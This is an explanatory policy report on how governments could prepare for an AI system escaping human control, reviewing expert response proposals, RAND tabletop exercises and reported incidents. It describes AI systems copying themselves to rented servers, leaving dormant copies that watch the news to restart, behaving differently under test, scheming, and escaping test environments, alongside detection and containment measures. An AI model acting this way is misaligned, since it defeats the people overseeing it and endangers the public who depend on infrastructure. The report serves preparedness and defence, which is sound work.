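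Fantasy documents often depend on a false comparison. Electricity companies had plenty of experience with storms and very little with nuclear accidents, so they adapted their storm plans to nuclear accidents as though the two were alike. In their study of the Shoreham nuclear power station in New York State, Clarke and Perrow describe organisations using such plans to justify complex systems to themselves and others, although the plans drew on "sparse or nonexistent experience". Such plans can arise without anyone intending to deceive. In Lee Clarke's account, they come out of conflicts between companies, regulators, courts, local governments and protesters.

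Guillén criticises Clarke for not deciding whether fantasy documents do nothing or make matters worse. Guillén suspects they make matters worse, because people who believe in a plan may become less vigilant and put less effort into prevention. Neither rejects planning altogether, since Clarke's book also covers disasters in which realistic plans reduced the damage.

Between 2008 and 2019, Britain's national risk assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. When the Covid-19 Inquiry asked for the plan, the government did not produce one, and the inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, was not satisfied that it had ever existed. Two health agencies had their own interim plans for SARS and MERS, but neither was a national strategy. Other departments that read the risk assessments had no obvious reason to check whether the national plan existed.

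A government could easily write a fantasy document about AI by taking its cyber plan, replacing "attacker" with "AI system" and promising that the authorities would disconnect affected computers. Such a plan might appear to pass the third test of coverage because it named a lead body and listed some steps. But it would be of little use if nobody had the power to order a private data centre to disconnect, knew how to look for copies abroad or had told hospitals how long they would have to manage without their systems. Reviewers could ask whether a particular official could carry out each step now, with existing powers, staff and contacts.

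A rehearsal can expose these gaps, as Richard Clarke's exercise did with the missing rules of engagement, but they will remain unless someone is required to fix them.

Lee Clarke's theory may also help explain why governments have not published even a token plan. If organisations write reassuring documents when outsiders demand them, the lack of one suggests that few people outside government had asked until recently. In 2026, British parliamentarians began asking about loss of control, and public incidents brought more attention to it. Governments now have more reason to produce a plan, whether they write a good one or rush out a bad one.

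### Did officials judge it too unlikely?

Officials might have understood the scenario and still decided not to plan for it. Risk registers exclude events that officials consider too improbable, and according to the Institute for Security and Technology, people in AI policy often regard loss of control as speculative and close to science fiction. The institute argues that even a 5% chance of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority, but it accepts that there is not yet hard evidence that AI could cause it. A sceptical official could reasonably have left the scenario out for lack of that evidence.

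The public evidence for this explanation is weak. The British statement of 2023 concerned only the most extreme case, and using it to reject smaller incidents would repeat the mistake of treating one scenario as representative of a whole class. The science department's register and the AI Security Institute's letter of November 2026 also suggest that British officials do not consider the risk negligible. However, some governments may have rejected the scenario in classified assessments, and outsiders could not distinguish this from never having assessed it.

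If officials did reject the scenario, a written record of their reasons would let others check them. The FAA's analysts thought a suicide hijacking unlikely because they assumed the hijackers would want to negotiate. They wrote this down, so others could have challenged it, but the CIA produced no analysis of possible hijackings. An official who thinks loss of control unlikely because models can't yet rent computers for themselves should write that down too, so that colleagues know to revisit the judgement when models can.

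Low likelihood alone also doesn't justify having no plan. Hallett agreed with the Royal Academy of Engineering that likelihood should not be the main reason for ranking one risk above another, partly because officials often can't estimate it with confidence. This argument has limits, since a government that ignored likelihood could not choose among countless imaginable disasters. A more careful case for waiting is that no one can yet know much about how a loss of control would happen.

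### The problem of hindsight

The September 2001 attacks and the Covid-19 pandemic are both cases where the feared disaster happened. Investigators who work backwards from a disaster nearly always find that someone gave a warning. Suppose experts warn of 100 possible catastrophes, governments neglect all of them, and five happen. Inquiries into those five would find a neglected warning every time, although neglect did no harm in the other 95 cases. Such studies show how governments fail to act on warnings, but not how often warnings turn out to be right, so they give no reason to think that AI loss of control is more likely.

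Hindsight also makes the right precaution look obvious. Bazerman writes that sealing every cockpit door, for about $1 billion, would have prevented the 9/11 attacks. But before 2001, a government commission on aviation security had worried mainly about bombs on aircraft, and officials could have spent the same money on detecting explosives. The 9/11 Commission reported that Richard Clarke admitted his policy advice would not have prevented the attacks even if the government had followed it immediately. It also acknowledged that costly changes to air defences before any such attack would have been "a tough sell".

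Wohlstetter (1965), in *Cuba and Pearl Harbor*, found it almost as hard to recall the mood before the Cuban missile crisis, less than three years earlier, as to recreate the weeks before Pearl Harbor. It may soon be similarly hard to recall how the AI incidents of 2026 seemed at the time. If a system does escape control, they will look like unmistakable warnings, and if none does, they may look like minor security breaches that people took too seriously.

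Some of these explanations can be tested without waiting for a disaster. If the main obstacle was that nobody was responsible, response plans should follow soon after governments choose lead bodies. The American review is due around February 2027, and the British work on AI agents is already under way. If either government chooses a lead body and still produces no plan, the cause is more likely to be low priority or private doubts about the risk.

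## What response plans have experts proposed?

Since 2024, researchers have published at least eight proposals that officials could draw on to plan for AI loss of control. None covers everything from the first warning to recovery, and most concentrate on preventing or detecting an incident. Gruetzemacher gives the most detail on what to do once a system has escaped, but he leaves out detection and admits that he has not worked out how countries would act together.

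In the earliest proposal, *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) wrote three scenarios and asked how well the US federal government could detect and respond to each. In their loss-of-control scenario, a company hands more and more of its research to an AI system, which speeds the work up tenfold. Soon nobody has time to check the experiments, and earlier versions of the system have designed most of the security that is supposed to contain it. Wasil and colleagues accept that their story of how the system then overpowers humanity is unlikely. They use it to find gaps in the government's readiness, many of which would also matter in milder incidents.

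In July 2025, Somani and colleagues at RAND divided the problem into detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation, and made recommendations to governments and developers for each. The other proposals mostly fit the same sequence, though one starts before detection.

### Limiting what a system can reach

Stix and colleagues begin with steps to take before anything goes wrong. They argue that researchers don't yet understand how a model's abilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control, so organisations should concentrate on three factors outside the model. The deployment context is the system's intended use and the environment it runs in. Affordances are the resources and opportunities that let it affect the world, and permissions are the authorisations to use them.

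In the example of the system that maintains data centres and changes the staff's passwords, the operator would treat the context as high-stakes because hospitals depend on those data centres. The operator would study how a failure could spread to other systems, then ask whether the system needs the ability to change passwords at all, what else it could do with that ability, and whether a person should approve each change. Stix and colleagues warn that a future system might manipulate a poorly informed user into granting it more access, so the operator would also have to revisit these limits.

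An operator can do all this today without a new law. Emergency responders could also use the resulting list of affordances and permissions to see what to cut off. But the framework can't help much once a system has got around its limits, and for that case Stix and colleagues call for wide-reaching emergency response plans that are easy to put into effect.

Stix and colleagues think society will probably need plans for responding to AI loss of control eventually. As AI systems become more capable, companies and governments have growing incentives to give them more access to important systems. At some point, AI systems may have enough access and ability to cause loss of control if anything sets it off. Stix and colleagues call this a "state of vulnerability". Either misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could set it off, and even if researchers solved alignment, they could not guarantee that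 malfunctions would never happen.

The argument is theoretical, and Stix and colleagues do not estimate any probabilities. Its strength depends on how long the vulnerability lasts and whether the danger falls over time. If the chance of a triggering event were 1% every year, the chance of at least one would be just under 10% over ten years and about 63% over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Better safeguards could make the total much smaller by lowering the yearly chance. The argument therefore supports having a plan but does not show that an incident is close.

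### Detecting an incident

Wasil and colleagues want federal officials to learn about problems from the people who build AI systems. They recommend regular interviews, perhaps monthly, with researchers at the three to five leading developers. They would also place auditors inside the companies, as nuclear regulators place resident inspectors at power plants. Finally, they propose a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency. In their scenario, some employees are worried but don't know whom to call.

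They also relied on the safety reports that President Biden's executive order required developers to give the government. That order no longer applies, but California, New York and the EU now have their own reporting rules. The Future Society, a policy group that works on AI emergencies, objects that "reporting is not response", because no federal plan governs what happens after a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

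Somani and colleagues found weaknesses in the detection methods. Developers do most of the testing and monitoring, and independent evaluators check little of it. A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. If a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can modify the model and run it without monitoring. RAND's recommendations to governments include agreeing on criteria for detection, tracking computing resources and protecting employees who report problems.

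*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies that rent out computers also monitor them, with help from the authorities, for signs that a model is copying itself. This is a valuable addition because a developer might not notice a copy running on somebody else's servers. It would be less useful against a model running on privately owned computers.

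*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, is a more cautious American proposal. It would make CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models, the government's main source of technical expertise on AI and its lead agency for AI risks. The government would keep information-sharing voluntary for now but prepare a plan to make it mandatory if companies stopped cooperating.

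None of this specifies which behavior officials should look for. The Institute for Security and Technology borrows a method from intelligence agencies and separates indicators, behaviors that could signal loss of control, from indications, documented cases of those behaviors. Besides the signs mentioned earlier, its seven indicators include scheming, manipulation of vulnerable users, and competent pursuit of the wrong goal in a new situation. It found documented cases of all seven. This makes the list credible but harder to use as an alarm, because officials can't declare an emergency every time they see behavior researchers have already observed.

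### Declaring an emergency

To distinguish more serious signs from less serious ones, the Institute for Security and Technology proposes a scale of warning levels:

| Level | What observers see |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators in research, testing or ordinary use |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in ordinary use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
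| 3 | Several incidents in ordinary use, with consistent patterns |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fail, corrections do not work, and harm occurs on a large scale |

The scale describes the overall state of AI better than it describes a single emergency. The first model to escape and evade shutdown could take the world from Level 2 to Level 5 without a period of widespread smaller incidents. Real events can also fall between levels. According to CNAS, the breach of Hugging Face began when OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated testing environment. That suggests Level 1, but the incident affected another company's computers.

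The published levels also aren't tied to specific actions. An official who learns that the world has moved from Level 3 to Level 4 still has to decide whether to call ministers, warn hospitals or close a data centre. The Institute for Security and Technology planned for later publications to cover concrete ways of reducing the risk.

Wasil and colleagues propose that the government agree on "triggers" that activate a response plan and create an AI emergency preparedness unit to alert national security advisers, but they do not define the triggers. In China, a national standards committee has gone further with guidelines for companies that provide generative AI. According to Zhang and colleagues, the September 2025 guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They cover threats such as cyber attacks and tampering with models, but because they are written for companies,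 they do not specify when the state should take over.

Gruetzemacher proposes that the damage needed to justify a response should be roughly as large as the damage the response would cause. This principle works well for ruling out overreactions, such as blacking out a region to stop a minor nuisance.

The decision to act, however, depends heavily on whether officials count the damage so far or the damage they expect. Suppose that closing several cloud regions would cost $10 billion, and that an escaped model has done $50 million of damage but might go on to do $1 trillion. Officials who count only past damage would wait, while those who count expected damage would close the regions if doing so reduced the chance of the larger disaster by more than one percentage point, because 1% of $1 trillion is $10 billion. Gruetzemacher refers in one place to damage exceeding a threshold and in another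 to the threat exceeding the cost of acting. Officials would have to choose between these tests for the plan to work, and the second requires them to estimate the probability of further damage, which they may have no good way to do.

### Containing the system

Gruetzemacher bases containment on what an AI system needs to keep operating. He lists data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and electric power, roughly in order of how much shutting them down would harm people. At this stage, responders only have to stop the system from operating freely, not destroy it.

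For accidental incidents, he wants automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading in a crash or shut down a nuclear reactor. They would cut the connection that drives the problem, and people could restore it after an investigation. For adversarial incidents, in which the system works against the responders, he prefers increasingly severe measures. Officials would authorise each one deliberately and keep it in place until they were confident that the threat had gone.

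| Class | Adversarial incident | Accidental incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0: measures within a single facility | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against the system | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, compulsory human checks |
| 1: significant restrictions on infrastructure | Dividing or closing networks, denying access to computers, a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdown orders from regulators, dividing national networks, emergency control of computing |
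| 2: widespread shutdown of infrastructure | Shutting down power and production despite catastrophic side effects | Shutdowns in several countries at once, separating infrastructure across borders |

The distinction is useful because each method has a different weakness. A circuit breaker acts quickly but may trip when nothing is wrong, so Gruetzemacher considers it generally unsuitable for Class 2. Human authorisation reduces false alarms but takes time. Responders would need to know which class of incident they faced before choosing a method, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his framework does not explain how to tell.

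The other proposals stay mostly within Class 0 and the lower end of Class 1. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers suspend dangerous models and that cloud companies cut off the hardware a model needs to spread. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers prepare rapid, flexible measures. They warn that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

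Wasil and colleagues propose that the federal government spend the first 48 hours halting development of the dangerous system, securing its weights and bringing together experts on AI and national security. Securing the weights makes sense if the model is still inside the company, but it is too late if copies are already elsewhere. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that the government has few options once a model has been stolen.

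In *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, published by Open Forum, Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors list measures such as restricting access to a model, rolling back a service and isolating affected systems. They argue that officials should establish beforehand who can authorise each measure and how it would affect the essential services that use the system, practical questions that the American proposal leaves open. They also want AI companies and data-centre operators to meet the government's crisis coordinators before a crisis.

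#### Last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three kinds of measure the United States might take quickly and alone against a system that had spread around the world and threatened humanity or the survival of the government. These are electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools that hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing resources.

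The pulses could cripple power supplies and other infrastructure, and countries with nuclear weapons might mistake them for an attack. An internet shutdown would disrupt essential services everywhere and probably leave parts of the network running. The specialised tools would do less collateral damage if they worked, but they are speculative, and humans could lose control of them too. Vermeer concluded that none of these options is likely to be reliable, and that the lack of good ones makes prevention and advance coordination more important. His conclusion does not cover more local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, which his study excluded.

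### Removing the threat

Once a system is contained, the authorities will face pressure to reconnect whatever they have shut down. Gruetzemacher warns that reconnecting too early may return them to the situation they started with. He therefore treats removing the threat as a separate stage, which most other proposals do not.

After an accident, removal might mean switching off a feature that let several AI systems coordinate. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting computers in a limited "safe mode" until checks are complete. An adversarial system could be much harder to remove because it might have left dormant copies on other people's devices. He thinks Vermeer's hunting tools would be more useful at this stage than during containment, when responders need faster results.

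Two of his fallback options do not depend on finding every copy. The authorities could leave some restrictions in place indefinitely, or they could replace the affected computers and network equipment. Both would be extremely expensive, and he doubts that a government would choose either unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's survival. For less severe incidents, someone would have to decide how much searching is enough, but the framework does not specify who. The decision is partly technical, because it depends on the chance of missing a copy, and partly political, because it depends on how much longer people should go without the disconnected services.

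### Informing the public

The proposals offer the least guidance on what to tell the public. Zhang and colleagues include reports to regulators, the public or both in the response. Somani and colleagues and CNAS mainly recommend ways for companies, officials and experts to share information. This matters, but a hospital manager deciding whether to disconnect a scheduling system would need instructions that assume no knowledge of AI.

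Public warnings could also help the AI system, a problem that doesn't arise in a flood. Gruetzemacher imagines a dormant program that monitors the news for signs that the authorities are relaxing their restrictions, then restarts the system. If that were possible, announcing a reconnection date could help the program time the restart. But saying nothing would leave businesses and families unable to plan, and could encourage rumours. Officials might plan to publish safety instructions immediately while keeping the details of the search secret, but they would need another way to reach people if containment had shut down the internet.

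### Recovering

Several proposals treat recovery mainly as a time to learn. Zhang and colleagues recommend "blameless" reviews, in which investigators look for causes without punishing the people involved, followed by exercises based on past incidents and near misses. CNAS also recommends a process for reviewing incidents. Blameless reviews could encourage staff to speak openly, but they would be hard to reconcile with a criminal investigation or a lawsuit against the company under review.

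Gruetzemacher looks more closely at the physical damage. After a Class 1 or Class 2 response, a country would have to recover from the government's actions as well as the system's. He would prioritize restoring government, digital infrastructure, financial institutions and supply chains. He would also judge the recovery by whether people could still change course, so restoring electricity while handing permanent control to a small group would not count as success.

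He argues that governments should invest in supplies of food, medicine and electricity before an incident, partly because leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they expect the population to cope. These investments would be worth making for other disasters too. A second kind of investment is meant to keep it possible for humans to regain control. For example, robots could stop working unless human-controlled equipment periodically renewed their authorisation, and power stations could keep physical shutdown controls that no hacker could bypass.

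Gruetzemacher says this work is politically tractable and ready to begin. That is plausible for individual measures such as physical switches, but less plausible for the whole programme. The programme would need a complete list of the conditions that must hold for humans to be able to regain control, and he acknowledges that it is unclear which organisation could manage it.

### A model on servers in three countries

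Suppose a Californian company's model copies itself to rented servers in the United States, Germany and Australia. Three different companies own the servers, and the model pays for them with a business customer's account. It has not yet caused serious damage, but each copy can start others. Responders try to follow Gruetzemacher's framework because it is the most complete one for this situation.

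They need help at the first step, because the framework assumes that someone has already detected and verified the incident. Under the arrangement Zhang and colleagues propose, the German server company might notice suspicious copying and alert the authorities. Without that arrangement, the company might see only an ordinary paying customer. Suppose the company does notice, and the developer confirms that the model is its own.

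Next, responders decide what kind of incident it is. They treat it as adversarial because the copies have survived an attempt to shut them down. Gruetzemacher calls this situation the "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which a capable system has escaped but still depends on computers that responders can identify. The framework's instruction to hurry is correct.

The developer then takes Class 0 measures: it isolates the original model and blocks the customer's account on its own service. These measures work inside the company but do not affect servers that belong to others, so responders have to move up to Class 1 and deny the model computing power in three countries.

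Governments lack clear authority for some of these measures. Gruetzemacher lists a coordinated international response among the Class 1 measures, but he does not say who convenes it, what evidence each government should receive or what happens if one refuses. He acknowledges that responding to a distributed system would require either cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty. An American official cannot order a German company to disconnect a server in Germany, and the European Commission's power to recall the model would not remove the copy on that server. In Australia, Grundy and Sadler argue in Open Forum that the law on critical infrastructure does not treat the computers that run advanced AI as a distinct source of risk, and that no one has clear authority to respond.

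The three server companies might cooperate voluntarily. If one company owned all the servers, it might be able to suspend the account everywhere at once, but with three owners, a delay in one country could undo the work in the others. To use invented figures, if each copy can make another every six hours and the Australian company acts 18 hours after the other two, one surviving copy could become eight. Separate national decisions may therefore not be enough.

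If all three companies disconnect their servers in time, responders must then remove the threat, which they can only partly do. They can erase the servers they know about, but to show that the AI is not in a fourth location, they would have to search payment records, network logs and perhaps private devices in other countries. No proposal offers a reliable way to do that. Responders could keep restrictions in place while they searched, but after a few weeks without incident, the companies would have good reason to ask for their equipment back.

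The gap in authority looks easier to close than the gap in capability. Governments and the large server companies could agree now on emergency contacts, what evidence would be needed for a temporary disconnection, and when they would all carry it out. Somani and colleagues already recommend closer international coordination, and the Australian proposal asks for practical lines of communication with the United States. Finding hidden copies, by contrast, requires research that may not succeed.

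### Where the proposals agree and conflict

Under most of the proposals, governments would assign responsibilities before an incident, get information from developers early and hold regular exercises. This agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than eight independent conclusions would be, because Zhang and colleagues take their measures for server companies from the RAND report, and Gruetzemacher builds on both that report and the work of Stix and colleagues.

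Experts disagree about how far the state should go. Wasil and colleagues expect that, after an incident like the one in their scenario, the United States would probably nationalise advanced AI development and seek an agreement with China. CNAS wants contingency plans partly so that the government can avoid heavy regulation, since a disaster without a plan could turn the public against AI altogether. A government could adopt the same early-warning system under either view, but its advisers could still disagree about how far to intervene during a crisis.

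The proposals also differ in how much they emphasize prevention or response. Zhang and colleagues focus on prevention, comparing their approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. They want China to require developers to test for dangerous abilities and commit in advance to safeguards for each level of ability. They prefer a legal requirement because voluntary promises have proved weak. Three Chinese companies that promised in 2024 to publish safety frameworks had not done so, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Gruetzemacher focuses more on response. A government could pursue both, although the same small group of specialists would probably have to do much of the work.

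Proposals also conflict over existing cyber plans. Grundy and Sadler argue in Open Forum that a model that evades its operator and copies itself does not fit the definition of a cyber incident, because the harm comes from the model's behavior rather than a compromised computer. The argument does not hold for a model that breaks into other people's machines or locks out their staff. It is more persuasive in the three-country example, where the model pays for its servers and the computers work as their owners intended.

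No government has used any of these plans in a real loss-of-control emergency. RAND's tests have been simulations. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which participants advised the president on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Zhang and colleagues describe precedents for a few of the simpler measures. Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people in February 2024, and in early 2026 Chinese regulators restricted the use of the AI agent OpenClaw in government agencies and state-owned companies. Both cases show that people can withdraw an AI system quickly when they control the computers it runs on.

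## What have exercises with officials shown?

In four exercises in 2025, RAND asked groups of officials and analysts to advise the president on a wave of cyberattacks that turned out to come from runaway AI agents. Participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed, and once they knew AI was responsible, they had no good way to stop it. No government appears to have published a similar exercise of its own.

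### The "robot insurgency" scenario

The four sessions belong to a series called Day After AGI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that some researchers define as matching or exceeding people at every intellectual task. By October 2025 RAND had run 52 sessions on nine scenarios, according to team member Girven. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

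RAND expects US policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises, so it wants to know what officials would need in one. Each robot insurgency session simulated a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, in which cabinet-level officials agree on advice for the president. A facilitator played the national security adviser, and the other participants represented departments such as defence or the treasury. The sessions lasted two hours and required no preparation.

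Smith and colleagues set the scenario in late 2025 or early 2026 and told participants to assume that technology and politics had changed little. In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption nationwide, and other countries report similar attacks. Participants had to discuss who was responsible, how to respond, and how to prevent another.

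In the second turn, set a week later, participants learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals. Participants then have to reconsider their earlier advice and recommend what to do next.

The four groups had 50 members in total. Seventeen were current or former government officials, including former deputy secretaries, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 members of the fourth group were officials, while the third group had one official and 11 analysts.

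### Who was responsible?

In the first turn, the organisers gave participants no evidence that would settle whether they faced a rogue AI system or a foreign attack. All four groups still debated the question, because the most effective responses were mutually exclusive.

If China had launched the attack, participants considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, participants wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If an AI agent had escaped control, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading. A government would struggle to mobilise its forces against China while asking for its help to contain an agent.

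Participants also said they would favour more aggressive responses, even disruptive ones, if they didn't know whether more attacks were coming. This suggests that a government that fears another attack could retaliate against a country it wrongly blames and whose cooperation it needs. An ordinary cyber plan might miss this danger.

Participants identified some measures that would make sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These would be a good starting point for a response plan because officials could begin them before investigators had finished.

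The organisers supplied the answer in the second turn, so the exercise didn't test how investigators would reach it. In a real emergency, investigators might need much longer than a week. Participants wanted the government to be able to trace an AI agent to its owner or origin and determine whether someone had released it deliberately. They noted that the government would depend on the owners of affected networks for information, and that private companies have much of the necessary expertise.

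Smith and colleagues report that players in seven later games had similar trouble working out who was behind events in time to respond. In those games, China exploited American unrest over AI and then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Because the adversary was human, better attribution tools would be useful even if no AI system ever escaped control.

### Options the participants lacked

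All four groups wanted to shut down machines that the AI agents might have infected, and to disconnect critical infrastructure before the agents reached it. But they doubted that the government could do either on a large scale. They didn't know which machines were most vulnerable or how much harm a shutdown would do. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors to decide what infrastructure to disconnect, though they wanted to know much more about what was at risk within those sectors.

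A shutdown would also require help from the companies that make and operate the machines, some of them abroad. Some participants suggested building physical switches into the machines, in case the AI agents had compromised the software. Two groups discussed how such switches would affect security and civil rights.

In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the AI agents but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer, who also worked on these exercises, has separately judged such weapons unlikely to be reliable. The groups asked for rules of engagement for this new kind of threat. Richard Clarke's 1998 exercise with a hijacked jet had exposed a similar gap, although those officials knew how to intercept an aircraft.

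Participants also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, ways to deter hostile states from exploiting the crisis, and a private channel set up with China in advance. Some wanted to understand the AI agents' motives well enough to communicate with them. Some people in every group argued that defending against AI would require more AI, and asked for a plan to keep developing AI during an attack. That could conflict with proposals to shut down data centres, because the defenders would need computing power too.

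Participants concluded that the United States needed a detailed response plan and had not done the thinking required to write one. Somani and colleagues also recommended such a plan that summer. The participants' conclusion is modest evidence that no detailed classified plan exists either, since they included people from the defence department and the intelligence community. But officials who knew of a secret plan might not have been free to mention it. The departments and agencies that RAND names as invited also do not include FEMA or CISA, whose staff would be among the most likely to know of one.

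### Informing the public while networks fail

Two of the four groups chose to discuss the public's reaction. In the first turn they mainly wanted to prevent panic. In the second they considered how people might protect themselves after learning that AI agents had infected much of the world's infrastructure.

Participants disagreed about what to tell people to do. Some thought the threat might justify a form of civil defence, in which civilians destroyed robots or other connected machines that could become dangerous. Others objected that people might destroy equipment the country needed to end the crisis, and make the damage worse. The two groups agreed only that the government would need effective messages whichever approach it took.

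One group pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised much of the global telecommunications network. Officials could then no longer rely on their usual ways of reaching companies, allies and civil society. Phone and internet warnings to the public would also be unreliable, and people might not be able to tell real instructions from false ones. The groups did not work out an alternative. A response plan would therefore need a trusted way to deliver a warning, such as broadcast radio, and a decision about what the warning should ask people to do.

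### Exercises run by governments

CISA held the first of its two AI tabletop exercises in June 2024 at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry spent four hours on a security incident involving an AI-enabled system, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) describes the incident as a cyberattack on that system.

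The Canadian government came closer to the subject in spring 2025. Its Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day exercise with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. According to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, participants explored possible futures for AI and what they would mean for security. The resulting report urges governments to start assessing and addressing the most challenging scenarios immediately. Exploring these futures is useful groundwork for a plan, but it is not a rehearsal of who would do what in an emergency.

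There appears to be no public record of the British government, the Australian government or the EU holding an exercise on AI loss of control, though one could have taken place in secret or without attracting attention. Smith and colleagues report that RAND, a research institute, ran 17 games in Europe or with European scenarios between October 2025 and February 2026, but these were not official rehearsals.

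The robot insurgency sessions don't meet the fourth test of coverage for the United States either, although serving officials took part. RAND started the sessions independently, and the participants had no government plan to practise and were trying to work out what one should contain.

### Exercises by AI companies

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported on 9 October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through how the public and politicians would react to an AI catastrophe. The executives thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water, which could be caused by a swarm of rogue agents or a person misusing AI.

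The planning is mainly about politics. The companies want to educate members of Congress and influence the laws the United States would turn to after a catastrophe. Their planners assume that Democrats would move quickly to shut down AI, but would struggle because the economy depends heavily on investment in AI and because anyone can already download many capable models. This political planning would not help a hospital whose computers had stopped working. The companies may also rehearse technical responses, but Curi's account gives no details.

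Curi writes that many leading researchers and executives believe a major incident is inevitable, and that many industry insiders expect one within six to 12 months. OpenAI told her that its teams discuss a range of scenarios to prepare for them, and that these are "not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment. The insiders may know about weaknesses that outsiders can't see, but without their names or reasons, it is hard to give their forecast much weight. The forecast also covers misuse, so it isn't an estimate of the chance of loss of control.

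### Exercises as evidence

Exercises are good at exposing disagreements and questions no one had asked. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the game designer Yuna Wong describes an earlier exercise about war between countries with autonomous weapons. The designers had speculated that machines might destroy each other without anyone caring. In the game, the fighting escalated until it killed people, and the players' attitudes changed sharply. A written study might not have led the designers to question their assumption.

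Findings that authority or information is missing are particularly useful because other people can check them. If a group can't name an official with the power to disconnect a private data centre, lawyers can find out whether anyone has that power, so it doesn't matter much that the group was small or that its members had left government.

The number of groups that raised a topic is less informative:

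| Topic | Groups that raised it, out of four |
|---|---|
| Who was responsible | 4 |
| Whether more attacks would follow | 4 |
| How to shut down vulnerable machines | 4 |
| How to attack the AI agents | 4 |
| Cooperation with China | 4 |
| The public's reaction | 2 |
| Trusted communications | 1 |

If only half of all similar groups would raise a certain topic, all four groups would still raise it about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The organisers also asked participants to consider who was responsible, so it would have been strange if any group had ignored the question. The participants' discovery that the main responses were incompatible is more interesting, because they had to work that out themselves.

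The organisers' choices also affect which responses seem possible. Many participants thought an effective response to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible, but the agents had already spread worldwide when the second turn began. The scenario skips Gruetzemacher's "self-exfiltration window", when responders can still identify the computers an escaped system depends on. The participants' pessimism therefore applies to an emergency that is already far advanced. They might have asked for different powers if the exercise had started with the agents on three known servers.

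A small change in a war game can alter its result. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a game in which AI models played two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The models avoided war in the first two versions, even after the organisers gave one side new nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons in the third, when the organisers explicitly told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The organisers ran each version only a few times, so they could not be sure why their results differed from other researchers'. They note that most war games have too few runs and too many uncontrolled variables to meet the standards of other sciences.

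Playing more games helps only partly. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games from four years, but it relies on the experiences of the people who ran them, and they may best remember the sessions that fit their expectations. RAND used dedicated notetakers, which is better, but they also recorded needs that were only implied in discussion, so some findings depend on RAND's interpretation.

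Former officials know how such meetings work, but they no longer have to defend a department's budget or answer for a mistake. Nobody in the exercise had to deal with the effects of shutting down a power station, or choose which of the capabilities on the group's list to pay for. A real committee might be more cautious and slower to agree. The sessions also took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so officials today might suspect an AI system sooner.

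RAND plans to run the scenario again with changes, such as giving participants a draft playbook to criticise or a way to attribute the attack quickly. If it ran enough sessions with and without each change, it could learn which preparations make the most difference.

Exercises cannot show how likely the emergency is, however many are run, because each one starts by assuming that it has happened. Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". How well a group responds is not evidence of whether or when such an event will occur.

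## Would general emergency plans be enough?

General emergency plans would help with most of the harm from an AI loss-of-control event, because people would experience it as a failure of power, water, payments or communications. The plans would probably do little to stop the AI system causing the failure. Governments could add steps for stopping the system in a short annex to a general plan, just as they already have annexes for nuclear and biological incidents.

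### The case for general plans

A family whose taps run dry needs water whether the cause is a broken pump, a criminal or an AI system. The UK government lists accidental failure of the water supply and a cyber attack on it as separate risks, but hospitals and care homes would need tankers or bottled water in either case.

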